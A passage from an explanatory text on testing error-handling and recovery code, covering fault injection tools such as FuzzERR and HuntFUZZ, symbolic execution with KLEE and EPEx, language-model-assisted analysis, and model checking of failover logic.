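4. Let the program continue, and record what the handler returns and what it changes.
5. Compare the result with a test oracle.

For the quota function, a tester can replace `fetch_limit` with a version that always times out:

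```
def failing_fetch(customer):
    raise Timeout()

fetch_limit = failing_fetch
backup_on = True
saved = {"Ada": 500}
old = {"Ada": 300}
assert remaining("Ada", 100) == 400
```

The last line is the test oracle. If the handler reads `old` by mistake, the function returns 200 and the test fails. The timeout now happens every time, instead of by chance once in 100,000 calls.

The tester could also make `fetch_limit` report a refused connection. The function handles only timeouts, so it would crash. Unlike coverage measurement, fault injection can therefore reveal a missing handler, if the tester thinks of the error. Researchers test AI agents the same way, by making the agents' software tools fail.

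### The number of combinations

Some handlers go wrong only when two things fail together, for instance when the main server and the backup are both down. With *n* calls that can fail, the number of ways to choose *k* of them is

C(*n*, *k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!).

For a program with 40 such calls and one possible error each, the cost grows quickly:

| Faults injected together | Combinations | Time at one test a second |
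|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 seconds |
| Two | 780 | 13 minutes |
| Three | 9,880 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Any number | About 1.1 trillion | About 35,000 years |

If each call can fail in *m* ways, the count grows by a factor of *m*ᵏ. Three possible errors per call would raise the number of triples to 266,760, and a call that runs repeatedly adds a new execution point each time. Testers can usually run all the single faults and often all the pairs, but they need a way to choose among larger combinations.

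### Following error paths inside a library

One way is to keep the combinations that reach new code. *Fuzzing API Error Handling Behaviors using Coverage Guided Fault Injection* (Sharma, Tanksalkar and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called FuzzERR that does this. It adapts *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on automatically varied inputs and builds on those that reach new code. FuzzERR keeps the input fixed and varies the faults instead.

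It first searches a library's source code for signs of an error path, such as a function returning a null pointer or a negative number. It then adds a switch to the condition that guards each path:

```
if (force_error(12) || !has_space()) return -1;
```

When switch 12 is on, the function follows its own error path even though there is plenty of space. This is more realistic than replacing only the return value, because the library also releases memory or leaves results unset, as it would in a real failure.

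Next, FuzzERR runs the program once without faults and records the switches it passes, for example 12, 45, 45, 45, 9. A string of bits, one for each entry in this list, then specifies which should fail. The string 00101 triggers switch 45 only on its second appearance, and switch 9. FuzzERR repeatedly alters the string, favouring versions that make the program run new code.

One bug it found was in apvlv, a PDF reader. The program requests a page from a library and uses the page's dimensions to reserve memory. If the library cannot supply the page, the dimensions are never set, so the program reserves a block of arbitrary size and may write past its end. Ordinary fuzzing was unlikely to find this bug because apvlv checks the page number beforehand, so the request almost always succeeds.

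Across 20 programs, FuzzERR found 31 previously unknown bugs, and developers accepted fixes for 20. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer that varies only the input, found three of the bugs FuzzERR detected after running for 24 hours on each program. In a small comparison on four programs, Sharma and colleagues chose faults at random and found two of the seven bugs that the guided version found.

In most of the programs where FuzzERR found bugs, fault injection covered at most 6% more code. Many of the bugs were in code that a coverage report would have shown as tested, because it runs all the time. This code fails only when an earlier error has left a variable unset.

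### Reaching deeper calls

FuzzERR can force errors only in the calls that its fixed input reaches. *HuntFUZZ* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also searches for inputs. Wei and colleagues noticed that many fallible calls share a long initial path through the program, so a fuzzer that targets them separately has to rediscover that path each time. HuntFUZZ groups such calls and uses symbolic execution to calculate an input that reaches the point where their paths divide. Ordinary fuzzing then covers the short distance to each call. Symbolic execution can also be combined with simulated system-call failures, as in the tool KLEE.

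In tests on 42 applications, HuntFUZZ detected 62 known error-handling bugs and seven new ones. Wei and colleagues compared it on 33 of the applications with EH-FUZZ, an earlier tool that injects faults without grouping them. In 24 hours, HuntFUZZ tried 38.9% more fault combinations on average. It found 50 error-handling bugs, 22 of them at least 500 steps deep in the program's structure, while EH-FUZZ found 32, with only one that deep. HuntFUZZ covered fewer than half as many branches because it skips parts of the program where nothing can fail.

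A new bug in the image library Jasper shows why the choice of execution point matters. Jasper reserves memory for a colour profile, then for a table inside it. If the second request fails, the cleanup code tries to release a third item that was never set up. A tool that made every memory request fail would miss the bug, because the first request has to succeed.

### Reasoning backwards from success

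*Lineage-driven fault injection* chooses faults by tracing how a request succeeded. A fault-tolerant system can usually produce a result in several ways, so a set of faults can prevent the result only if it breaks all of them.

Suppose a film service needs its front end and a cache to show a customer a list of films. Let F and C stand for failures of the front end and the cache. As far as the tool knows, the request fails if

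F or C.

The tool makes the cache fail, but the customer still gets the list, because the front end has assembled it from a catalogue service and a ratings service. With K and R standing for failures of those two, the condition becomes

(F or C) and (F or K or R).

The smallest sets of faults that satisfy it are F alone, C with K, and C with R. The tool need not test C alone again, or K with R, since the cache would still work. Each experiment therefore either finds a failure or reveals another route, which rules out more combinations.

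Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, applied this at Netflix to the request that loads the application's opening screen. The request involved dozens of services and hundreds of possible failure points, so by their estimate a brute-force search would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. The tool covered the possibilities it identified as relevant in just under 200 experiments and found 11 critical failures that could stop customers from watching anything.

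Those 200 experiments are not equivalent to testing all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. An earlier prototype, Molly, could certify a program free of such failures within stated limits, but only in simulation and only for programs written in a special language. At Netflix, the tool used records of which services had taken part in a request and assumed that a request succeeds whenever one known route is intact. A handler that shuts down healthy machines, like the one in HDFS, would violate that assumption.

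Netflix had no test environment as large as its real service, so it ran the experiments on customers' requests, a practice called *chaos engineering*. Customers could see the failures, so Netflix limited the damage by attaching faults to a small fraction of individual requests instead of disabling whole machines. To filter out unrelated problems, the tool recorded a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed. Alvaro and Tymon's *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* describes a wider move among companies from formal methods towards deliberately breaking components at scale.

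### Tests written by language models

Writing a test for every handler is tedious, so it is an attractive job for a language model. In early 2025, however, models were poor at predicting which exception a program would raise, a basic part of the job. *ThrowBench* (2025) tested models on this task, and the best scored 38% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missed answers.

Models do better with more guidance. *A Tool for Generating Exceptional Behavior Tests With Large Language Models* (Zhong, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes exLong, a model trained to write tests that trigger a chosen exception. It receives the chain of calls leading to the exception, the condition that must hold for the exception to occur, and an ordinary test of similar code. For a scheduler that must refuse a job if an unfinished job has the same name, exLong wrote a test that schedules "myJob" twice and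 checks for an exception. The paper compares exLong with two other models on 434 Java examples, though all three are now old. exLong's tests triggered the intended exception 59.45% of the time, compared with 48.39% for GPT-3.5 and 30.03% for CAT-LM, a model built for writing tests.

These tests check that a program raises an exception, but they don't check whether another part of the program recovers from it. To test recovery, the model has to make something else fail. *TATG* (2026) explicitly instructs a model to do this, for example by making a data stream raise one exception and checking that the code reading it reports a different one. This is fault injection in which software chooses the fault and a model writes the test.

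Without such instructions, models tend to neglect handlers. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 14,320 test files that four models, including GPT-5.4, had written for 895 complex Java functions. They emptied each handler in turn and checked whether a previously passing test now failed. The tests detected the change only about 10% of the time. The tests scored higher, at 31%, on the default branches of "switch" statements, which run when no listed case applies.

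The 10% figure probably makes the tests look somewhat worse than they were, because emptying a handler that only writes to a log may not change anything that tests normally check. The models were also not the strongest available by late 2026. Still, the same tests often skipped unusual inputs. They passed an empty value where one was possible in 38.8% of cases and a negative number in 23.8%, but covered true and false inputs more than 93% of the time.

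Another 623 of the test files failed because their expected results were wrong. But Shi and colleagues treated the existing code as correct, so a test that exposed a real bug would also have counted as wrong.

### Faults missing from the list

Every result above depends on the list of faults used. When Sharma and colleagues ran FuzzERR on a program with five known bugs, it missed two because some library functions signalled an error by returning 0, which the tool did not check for.

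A longer list would have helped there, but some faults do not look like errors. In one of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, a computer with defective memory read many files from HDFS and reported nearly all of them as damaged. HDFS accepted the reports and marked good copies as unrecoverable, which caused massive data loss for all users. Each report was a valid message, and acting on such a report is usually correct. To reproduce the failure, a tester would have had to imagine a client that persistently reports good files as damaged.

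Language models may be able to suggest faults that nobody has listed in advance. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by a language model with rule-based ones in OpenStack, software for running cloud services. The model could use the surrounding code to rewrite an exception handler in ways that no rule covered. It could also change several things at once, which makes test results harder to interpret. The paper recommends checking that each fault stays within its intended scope, that the tests run the altered code, and that the change has a visible effect.

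Some failures also require a system to be in an unusual state before the error occurs. Yuan and colleagues found that 38% of failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. They argue for starting from the handler and working out a test that reaches it, because injecting errors into a freshly started system may never create the conditions for these failures.

### Errors that could never occur

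A tool can also force errors that are impossible in practice. Consider a library function with these lines:

```
if (p != NULL) {
    *p = 0;
    return NULL;
}
```

A branch that returns a null pointer looks like an error path, so FuzzERR may force the program into it even when `p` is null. The next line then crashes, although no real run could reach it with `p` null. FuzzERR discards a crash if it happens inside the library during the same call as the latest injected fault. This removed about 674,000 crashes in the evaluation, and less than 1% of those that remained were false. The rule can also discard real bugs, which Sharma and colleagues accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Wei and colleagues instead manually reviewed 18,213 places where HuntFUZZ could inject an error and judged only 10,684 realistic.

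Such judgements can be wrong. In HBase, Aspirator found an empty handler with the comment "Will never happen". The code above it created a time range from `timestamp` to `timestamp + 1`, and the exception would occur only if the end came before the start. But computers store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and adding 1 to the largest possible value wraps round to a negative number. The exception could therefore happen, and ignoring it could have lost data. A tester should not remove an error from the list only because the programmer was confident it was impossible.

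### Handlers that fail quietly

FuzzERR and HuntFUZZ look mainly for crashes and invalid uses of memory, but many bad handlers cause neither. One that Aspirator found in HBase logged a message and carried on when an attempt to release a lock failed, which could leave other servers waiting forever. Another, in HDFS, ignored an error while restoring recent changes to users' files, so the system could start normally with some of the changes missing.

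A system's own report of success may be unreliable. At Netflix, Alvaro and colleagues found that services often returned the standard success code, "200 OK", when the customer had seen an error. They switched to reports from customers' devices, but some injected faults disabled that reporting too, so they counted a missing report as a failure.

A better oracle checks whether the handler protected what it was supposed to protect. In one HBase failure, a server lost its connection, and the master computer began moving its data elsewhere. The server then came back and accepted new writes, which disappeared when the move finished. The developers' test for the fix simulates the lost connection on a three-process cluster, sends writes before the move finishes, and counts how many were kept.

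## Symbolic execution of rare paths

Fault injection forces a real operation to fail, but a tester still needs an input that leads the program to that operation. Symbolic execution calculates such an input from the code. It runs the program on unknowns instead of fixed values, records the conditions that must hold for the program to take each path, and uses a constraint solver to find values that satisfy them. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa et al., 2016) gives the example of a backdoor that bypasses a program's login. Random tests would probably miss it because only very specific inputs trigger it.

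### From branches to constraints

Suppose a program receives messages with two 32-bit fields, and starts a recovery procedure only if the first field holds one particular number:

```
1  void receive(uint32_t code, uint32_t size) {
2      if (code == 3405691582) {
3          if (size > 100)
4              reject();
5          else if (size == 200)
6              reset();
7          else
8              restore(size);
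9      } else
10         process(size);
11 }
```

A symbolic execution tool works through it as follows:

1. It gives each input a symbol that can stand for any value, here C for `code` and S for `size`.
2. It runs each statement on the symbols. After a line such as `x = size + 2`, the variable `x` would hold the expression S + 2.
3. At each branch, it uses the solver to check which sides are possible. If both are, it splits the run in two, adding the condition to one copy and its opposite to the other. The constraints that a copy has collected are its *path condition*.
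4. Before any operation that could crash, such as a division or a memory access, it checks whether some value that fits the path condition would cause the crash.
5. When a path ends or crashes, it solves the path condition for actual values. These form a test that anyone can run on the original program.

In symbols, if π is the path condition so far and *c* is the condition at the next branch, the tool checks whether π ∧ *c* and π ∧ ¬*c* have solutions, and follows each side that does. The example has four paths:

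| Path ends at | Path condition | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| `process` | C ≠ 3405691582 | C = 0, S = 0 |
| `reject` | C = 3405691582, S > 100 | C = 3405691582, S = 101 |
| `restore` | C = 3405691582, S ≤ 100, S ≠ 200 | C = 3405691582, S = 0 |
| `reset` | C = 3405691582, S ≤ 100, S = 200 | No solution |

A uniformly random message has a 1 in 4,294,967,296 chance of getting past line 2, so testers would need about 12.9 billion messages for a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. Reaching `restore` also requires the second field to be 100 or less. At a million random messages a second, it would take about 17,000 years to have a 95% chance of reaching `restore`. The solver gets past line 2 with a single constraint that already contains the required value.

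Step 4 can also reveal a missing handler even if nobody thought of the bad value. A tool that treated a policy's fields as unknowns would have had to include the case of blank fields, which crashed Google's Service Control, although the program might well have been too large for the tool to analyze.

### What an infeasible branch proves

The solver's result for `reset` proves that no message can reach line 6. Random testing could not prove this, however many messages it tried. In an avionics project, the proof would explain a gap in coverage and identify the line as dead code.

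The proof doesn't show that the program is correct. Perhaps messages of size 200 were supposed to trigger a reset, and the programmer put the checks in the wrong order. The solar-paddle error in the HETE-2 satellite was found this way, when no test could make a condition true. The proof also covers only one path. If other paths led to line 6, the tool would have to rule out each of them. If the limit on line 3 changed, the proof would have to be redone.

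Symbolic execution is reliable only if its solver uses the same arithmetic as the computer. For the HBase handler marked "Will never happen", a solver that models all 64 bits of the timestamp would find the one value that triggers it, 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, while a solver that used ordinary arithmetic would wrongly report the handler as unreachable. A solver can also time out, which doesn't show whether a solution exists.

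### How KLEE makes system calls fail

In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler describe a symbolic execution tool for C programs that researchers still build on. Much of a program's error handling concerns the operating system, whose behaviour isn't in the program's own code. Cadar and colleagues therefore wrote models of about 40 system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. The models are about 2,500 lines of ordinary C, so users can change them.

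If a program tries to open a file whose name is unknown, and the model contains one symbolic file, KLEE follows one path where the file opens and another where the call returns an error. An optional mode also simulates other failed calls, such as a write to a full disk. A small utility reproduces these failures outside KLEE by skipping the chosen system call and returning an error to the real program.

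The symbolic execution tool KLEE can simulate failed system calls. On the 89 programs of GNU Coreutils, the standard Unix tools such as `ls` and `sort`, this raised overall line coverage from 79.9% to 84.5%. Coverage of `pwd`, which prints the name of the current folder, rose from 21.2% to 72.6%, but no other program gained more than 13.1 percentage points. KLEE simulated at most one failure on each path, so it could miss bugs in error handlers that appear only when two calls fail.

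### The Coreutils results

KLEE ran for about an hour on each program. The developers had built up their own tests over 15 years.

| Measure | KLEE's tests | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average line coverage per program | 90.9% | 68.4% |
| Line coverage across all programs | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| Branch coverage across all programs | 76.9% | 56.5% |
| Programs with every line covered | 16 | 1 |

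In a comparison on 15 of the programs, random testing did worse on average than either. Running 44% more random tests raised average coverage by only 1%, and coverage did not increase for 11 of the programs.

KLEE found ten bugs that crashed programs, three of which dated from 1992 or earlier. One was in `pr`, which lays out text for printing. To replace a tab with spaces, `pr` calculates the distance from the current position to the next tab stop. With tab stops every eight columns, this distance should never exceed eight, so `pr` reserves room for eight characters. But backspaces can make the current position negative. KLEE produced a file that few people would think to test, with seven backspaces followed by a tab. The backspaces put the position at −7, so the calculation gives 15 and `pr` writes past the end of the reserved space.

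The coverage figures favour KLEE somewhat, because the developers' tests usually checked a program's output as well, while KLEE checked only for crashes, similar low-level errors and violations of checks already in the code. To check output too, Cadar and colleagues ran 67 of the programs alongside their counterparts in BusyBox, a separate set of Unix tools, and looked for inputs on which the outputs differed. They found that BusyBox's version of `comm`, which compares files, treated two different files as identical.

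Such a comparison can also produce proofs. If two versions give the same result on a path, KLEE has shown this for every input that follows that path. In a small demonstration, it compared two ways of calculating the remainder of one 32-bit number divided by another. Only two paths led to the comparison, which is rare in larger programs, and checking both proved that the methods agree for all non-zero divisors, or about 18 billion billion pairs of numbers.

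### Why the search runs out of time

A program with *k* independent branches in a row can have up to 2^*k* paths, so ten branches can give 1,024 paths and 40 can give about 1.1 trillion. Combinations of injected faults grow at the same rate. This growth, called *path explosion*, also limits the analysis of neural networks, where each ReLU unit can act as a branch. In the Coreutils runs, KLEE followed up to 51,385 paths at once for the average program. KLEE alternates between picking a path at random and favouring paths close to code that hasn't run. This finds new lines quickly but proves nothing about the many paths left unexplored.

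Loops increase the number of paths, since every possible number of passes is a separate path. If a loop contains one branch and can run up to 20 times, it has 2²¹ − 1 paths, or about two million. A loop with no upper limit has infinitely many. Li, Meng and Duck (2025) explain in *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* that KLEE and similar tools can stop after a set number of passes. Bounded model checking relies on a similar limit. With a limit of 20, the tool would never reach a handler that runs after the 21st failed retry.

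Some constraints are too hard for the solver even on a single path. *Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2026) discusses a program that uses a loop to count the 32-bit floating-point numbers between two inputs, and fails if there are 20 or fewer. There are 84 between 1.00 and 1.00001, so the loop runs 84 times and adds a constraint each time. The solver treats each number as 32 separate bits, which turns those comparisons into about 2,700 smaller constraints, not counting the arithmetic. KLEE cannot reason about floating-point numbers properly, and the specialised version that can took more than ten months to develop.

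The last obstacle is code the tool can't analyze, such as a library without source code. Suppose a sensor library can return five statuses and the program calls it three times. If the tool runs the real library and gets "OK" each time, it has explored one of 125 combinations. If a tester replaced the library with a stub, a simple stand-in that can return any 32-bit number, the tool would consider all five statuses at each call, but also more than four billion values that the library never returns.

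### Mixing, merging and starting in the middle

*Concolic execution* combines concrete and symbolic runs. The tool runs the program on an ordinary input, records the path condition, reverses one constraint, and solves for an input that takes the other side of that branch. In the message example, if it started from C = 0 and S = 0, it would reverse C ≠ 3405691582 and reach `restore` on its second run.

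The actual values help when the solver cannot solve a condition. Suppose a branch requires `code` to equal `hash(name)`, where `hash` scrambles the name in a way that is hard to undo. The tool runs the program with the name "Ada", records the resulting hash, for example 81,204, and sets `code` to that number. *CUTECat* (2024), which applies concolic execution to programs that encode laws, gives this ability to keep going as one of the method's main advantages. Because the tool has fixed the name, however, it may miss paths that need a different one.

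*Merging* reduces the number of paths by rejoining them after a branch. If one side sets `limit` to 100 and the other sets it to 500, the tool keeps one path in which `limit` is "100 if *c*, otherwise 500". Forty such branches then leave one path instead of a trillion. But the solver still has to handle the combinations, which are now part of a longer formula.

A tool can also skip most of the program by starting inside the function of interest. This causes false alarms, because the function's arguments can take values that no caller would pass. In the message example, a tool that started inside `restore` might report a crash at a size of 5,000, although line 3 rejects every message larger than 100.

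### Checking whether callers handle errors

Starting symbolic execution in the middle of a program suits error handling well, because a mistake often involves only one function and its caller. A serious bug in GnuTLS, a library for secure internet connections, is an example. One function checked whether the issuer of a website's certificate was a valid authority, and returned a negative number if an error occurred. Its caller rejected the certificate only if the result was 0, so after an error it accepted an invalid issuer without crashing. An attacker could use this to intercept connections.

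Jana, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Error Handling Bugs using Error Specifications*, built a tool called EPEx to find such bugs in C programs:

1. A person lists the functions that can fail and the values they return on failure. In GnuTLS these run from −403 to −1.
2. EPEx starts inside each function that calls one of them, and treats its arguments as unknowns.
3. At the call, it adds the constraint that the result is an error value, so it explores only the error paths.
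4. It checks whether the caller returns an error value of its own, stops the program with an error code, or logs the problem. If the caller does none of these, EPEx records a possible bug.
5. It drops the report if no caller of that function handles the error, on the assumption that the error is harmless.

Jana and colleagues ran EPEx on 867,000 lines of code from four security libraries and five applications that use such libraries. Of its 130 reports, 102 were real, previously unreported bugs, at least 53 of which affected security. In OpenSSL, 21 of the bugs involved a function that generates random numbers for encryption. It returns 0 or −1 if the numbers aren't safe to use. One caller checked only for results below zero and another only for −1, so both accepted 0 as success.

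EPEx's reports were correct 84% of the time in the libraries but only 50% in the applications. One reason is that applications often recover by substituting a usable value. EPEx would raise a false alarm on a C version of the earlier quota function, because the handler returns an ordinary number and logs nothing. EPEx can also miss real bugs, because it accepts handlers that only write to a log. Such handlers led to some of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied.

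The last step removed many false alarms, but Jana and colleagues found that it also discarded 20 real bugs. Writing the lists by hand took only one day for 256 functions, but Columbia University's *Automating the Search for Silent Software Bugs* describes this manual work as EPEx's main limitation and the reason for a successor, APEx.

### Adding language models

Since 2025, researchers have used language models for many of the slow or laborious parts of symbolic execution. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on what the tool reports. If it reports an input that reaches a handler, anyone can check the result by running the program on that input. A claim that no such input exists can't be checked this way, so it is only as reliable as the formula and the model of the program's environment that the solver used.

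Letting a model choose where to search carries little risk. In *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a model marks lines that look vulnerable, and KLEE explores paths towards those lines first. KLEE still generates the inputs, and the researchers replay them on real programs. Bad marks waste time and may keep KLEE from finding a bug before time runs out, but they can't make an infeasible path look feasible.

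The model has more influence if it writes the *harness*, a small program that sets up the data for the function under test and replaces code that isn't needed. In *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues used GPT-5 to write harnesses in a system called SAILOR. A conventional code scanner produced 87,385 warnings in ten large C and C++ projects. For each warning, the model wrote a harness and revised it in response to errors from the compiler and KLEE. KLEE triggered a memory error in 1,345 cases. The researchers then ran the resulting inputs on the unmodified code and confirmed 421 crashes, from 379 distinct bugs. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, with full access to the code but no symbolic execution, found 12 bugs. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap may be smaller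 now.

The final run filtered out the other 924 cases, including 19 crashes in the model's stand-in code. A confirmed crash shows only that the real function fails on data prepared by the harness, because the test calls that internal function directly. The complete program might never produce such data.

Language models can also describe code that the tool can't analyze. In *ATLANTIS* (2025), a language model writes Python versions of external library functions for a concolic tool, and the system then repeats its analysis to check that they work. LLM-Sym, according to *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), uses a language model to translate path constraints into code for the solver Z3. The solver's reasoning remains sound in both systems, but a mistake in the language model's description or translation would give the solver the wrong problem.

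Luo and colleagues went further with ConcoLLMic, in which agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet both write and solve the constraints. In the floating-point example, one agent stated the requirement in plain English, and another wrote a short Python program to calculate an upper limit of 1.000002384185791. To reach the handler for a failed memory request in the command-line calculator `bc`, the agents devised their own fault injection. They wrote a replacement memory allocator that fails from the 30th request onwards and ran `bc` with it.

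On eight C and C++ programs, ConcoLLMic covered between 115% and 233% more branches on average than four conventional symbolic tools, partly because the older tools don't fully support C++ or network input. ConcoLLMic also found 11 previously unknown bugs across these and other programs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' answers aren't guaranteed to be correct, so they run every generated input. This protects against false bug reports, but it can't catch an agent that wrongly concludes a branch is unreachable, because then there is no input to run. Li, Meng and Duck's AutoExe has the same weakness because it uses a language model in place of the solver.

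Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, show how a correct proof can miss a real bug. An Android audio driver rejects a 64-bit number if it exceeds 16, then copies it into a 32-bit variable that controls writes to a list of 16 items. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but it becomes 17 when copied, and the driver writes past the end of the list. A language model asked to write a harness for an analyser might reasonably restrict the number to its normal range of 0 to 16. The analyser would then correctly prove that the harness is safe, but it would miss the driver's bug because the harness excludes negative numbers.

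Their system, EVIDENT, therefore makes such inputs cover their full range and checks that the harness includes the steps in the original warning. Its analyser tracks ranges of possible values instead of following paths one by one, but a symbolic execution tool would have the same problem. On 200 warnings about Android drivers, EVIDENT dismissed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the 160 false alarms, depending on the language model, and none of the 40 real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, it dismissed more false alarms but also between 27.5% and 45% of the real bugs. EVIDENT's checks catch common mistakes in a harness but don't prove that the harness preserves every way the original program could fail.

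## Model checking and proof of recovery logic

*Model checking* suits recovery logic better than symbolic execution does. Symbolic execution follows a program along one path at a time, but recovery logic may run for months, and whether it works can depend on the order in which components fail and restart. In model checking, an engineer describes the system as a set of *states* and *transitions* between them, and a tool explores the states to see whether any sequence of transitions violates a stated property. If one does, the tool prints it as a *counterexample*.

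### A fallback controller

Suppose that two computers can operate a valve. The primary normally does so, and the backup takes over if the primary fails. Each unit is either commanding (sending orders to the valve), ready (working but silent) or failed. At the start, the primary is commanding and the backup is ready. Four kinds of transition can follow:

1. **Fail:** a commanding or ready unit fails.
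2. **Restart:** a failed unit becomes ready.
3. **Switch:** if neither unit is commanding and at least one is ready, the controller puts a ready unit in command, preferring the primary.
4. **Stop:** if both units have failed, the controller closes the valve and shuts everything down for good.

The two units have nine combined states, and the safe stop is a tenth. A model checker that starts from the initial state can reach all of them except the one in which both units are commanding.

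Engineers often write properties in linear temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Let *p* and *b* mean that the primary and the backup are commanding. The requirement that two units never command at once is

G ¬(*p* ∧ *b*).

This is a *safety property*, which forbids something, so a finite sequence of steps is enough to show a violation. A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually. Let *d* mean that the controller has detected a failed unit, which it does immediately in this model, and let *s* mean that the system has stopped or exactly one unit is commanding. The requirement that a safe state eventually follows every detected failure is

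G (*d* → F *s*).

Only an endless run can violate this property, so a tool reports the violation as a loop. The controller has such a loop, in which the primary fails and the backup could then crash and restart forever, each time crashing before the controller puts it in command. Engineers usually exclude such runs with a *fairness assumption*, which here means that a controller with something to do eventually does it. The property then holds in the model, but on real hardware it still depends on the controller acting quickly enough to interrupt a crash loop.

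### A defect that needs two failures

Now suppose that a programmer makes the backup remember its role, so that after a restart it resumes whatever it was doing when it failed. This seems helpful, but the model checker finds a counterexample:

| Step | Event | Primary | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Commanding | Ready |
| 1 | Primary fails | Failed | Ready |
| 2 | Controller switches | Failed | Commanding |
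| 3 | Primary restarts | Ready | Commanding |
| 4 | Backup fails | Ready | Failed |
| 5 | Controller switches | Commanding | Failed |
| 6 | Backup restarts | Commanding | Commanding |

No shorter sequence violates the safety property. The order matters because a backup that fails first was only on standby, so it returns to standby. Injecting each failure separately, or making both units fail at once from the start, would miss the defect. Full structural coverage might miss it too, because the same restart code is harmless if the backup comes back before step 5.

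### Unrolling a fixed number of steps

Real systems have too many states to visit one by one. A system with 300 true-or-false variables can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Bounded model checking* looks only for violations within *k* steps. The tool "unrolls" the system by making a copy of its variables for each step, and joins the copies in one formula:

I(*s*₀) ∧ T(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ T(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (V(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ V(*s*ₖ)).

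I is true of permitted starting states, T of two states connected by a transition, and V of states that violate the property. A constraint solver, like those that solve path conditions in symbolic execution, then looks for values that make the formula true. For the faulty controller, it finds none when *k* is 5 and returns the seven states in the table when *k* is 6.

A bounded check can therefore correctly report no violation within five steps for a controller that fails on the sixth. It proves a safety property only if *k* steps are enough to reach every reachable state. Three steps are enough for the corrected controller, but finding this number for a real system can be as hard as the original problem.

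Induction can remove the bound, so that the proof covers runs of any length. The engineer shows that the starting state satisfies the property, and that no transition leads from a state that satisfies it to one that does not. The corrected controller passes both checks. A failure or a stop never puts a unit in command, a restart produces only a ready unit, and the controller switches only when neither unit is commanding.

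### Properties that pass for the wrong reason

Suppose the engineer considers the backup very reliable and leaves its failure out of the model. The model checker now explores only five states, and both properties pass even though the defect remains.

The engineer might add a property about the backup, G (*f* → F *s*), where *f* means that the backup has failed. This property also passes, because *f* is always false in this model and a statement of the form "if *f*, then …" is true whenever *f* is false. This kind of pass is called *vacuous success*.

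To detect a vacuous pass, a tool can replace part of the property with "false" and check again. In this example, the new property is G (*f* → false), which means the backup never fails. The engineer wants this version to fail, because its counterexample is a run in which the backup does fail. If it passes, the original result was vacuous. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2001), in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking*, wrote that about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in IBM's first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

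This check would not help an engineer who had written only the general safety property, because that property has no "if" part. Deliberately breaking the model is a useful addition. If the engineer makes the backup restart in command every time and the safety property still passes, the model never exercises the restart.

### Drivers, file systems and cloud services

Microsoft applied model checking to device drivers. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that drivers caused 85% of Windows XP crashes. Microsoft's tool, Static Driver Verifier, checks a driver against more than 60 rules for using Windows, such as never acquiring a lock it already holds. The tool model checks a simplified version of the driver that has only true-or-false variables. If it finds a violation, it checks whether the real driver could follow the same path. If not,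 it adds a variable that rules the path out and tries again. *SLAM2* (2010) describes an improved version that cut false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% on one major class of drivers.

File systems have to recover from a crash at any moment, including a crash during recovery. In *Using Model Checking to Find Serious File System Errors*, Yang, Twohey and colleagues (2004) built FiSC, a tool that ran the actual Linux file-system code inside a model checker. It simulated crashes at different points, ran the recovery program on the resulting disk, and compared the recovered files with what should have survived. FiSC found 32 serious bugs across three widely used file systems, including ways to permanently destroy entire directories in each file system.

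One bug resembled the defect in the fallback controller. After a crash, the recovery program for the ext3 file system copies recent changes from a log to their proper places on disk. It must wait for the copies to reach the disk before it clears the log. The developers had adapted the code from the Linux kernel, but in the new version the command that should have waited did nothing. A second crash after the log was cleared but before the copies reached the disk could therefore lose the changes.

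FiSC required a lot of work to set up because the kernel had to run inside the checker. Its successor, eXplode, ran on a live system. Yang, Sar and Engler (2006) used it on ten file systems, a database, three version-control systems and other storage software, and found 36 bugs, at least one in every system. Neither tool could explore all the states of a real file system, so a run that found no bugs did not prove the system correct.

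Amazon's engineers use TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and transitions, to check designs before writing the code. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that the model checker found a bug in the database DynamoDB that could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps, and the bug had survived design reviews, code reviews and testing. However, model checking missed a liveness bug in an internal lock manager because the engineers did not check liveness.

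Recent projects connect the models more closely to the code. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2025) describes using TLA+ on the software behind a Microsoft cloud ledger, which revealed six subtle bugs before they could affect customers. AI models can now write the formal descriptions too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes, including fixes for timing errors in concurrent operations. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs are real but point out that finding them does not show that the rest of the code is correct.

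### Proof by deduction

*Deductive proof* extends the induction argument to complete programs. Engineers describe each piece of code with a *Hoare triple*,

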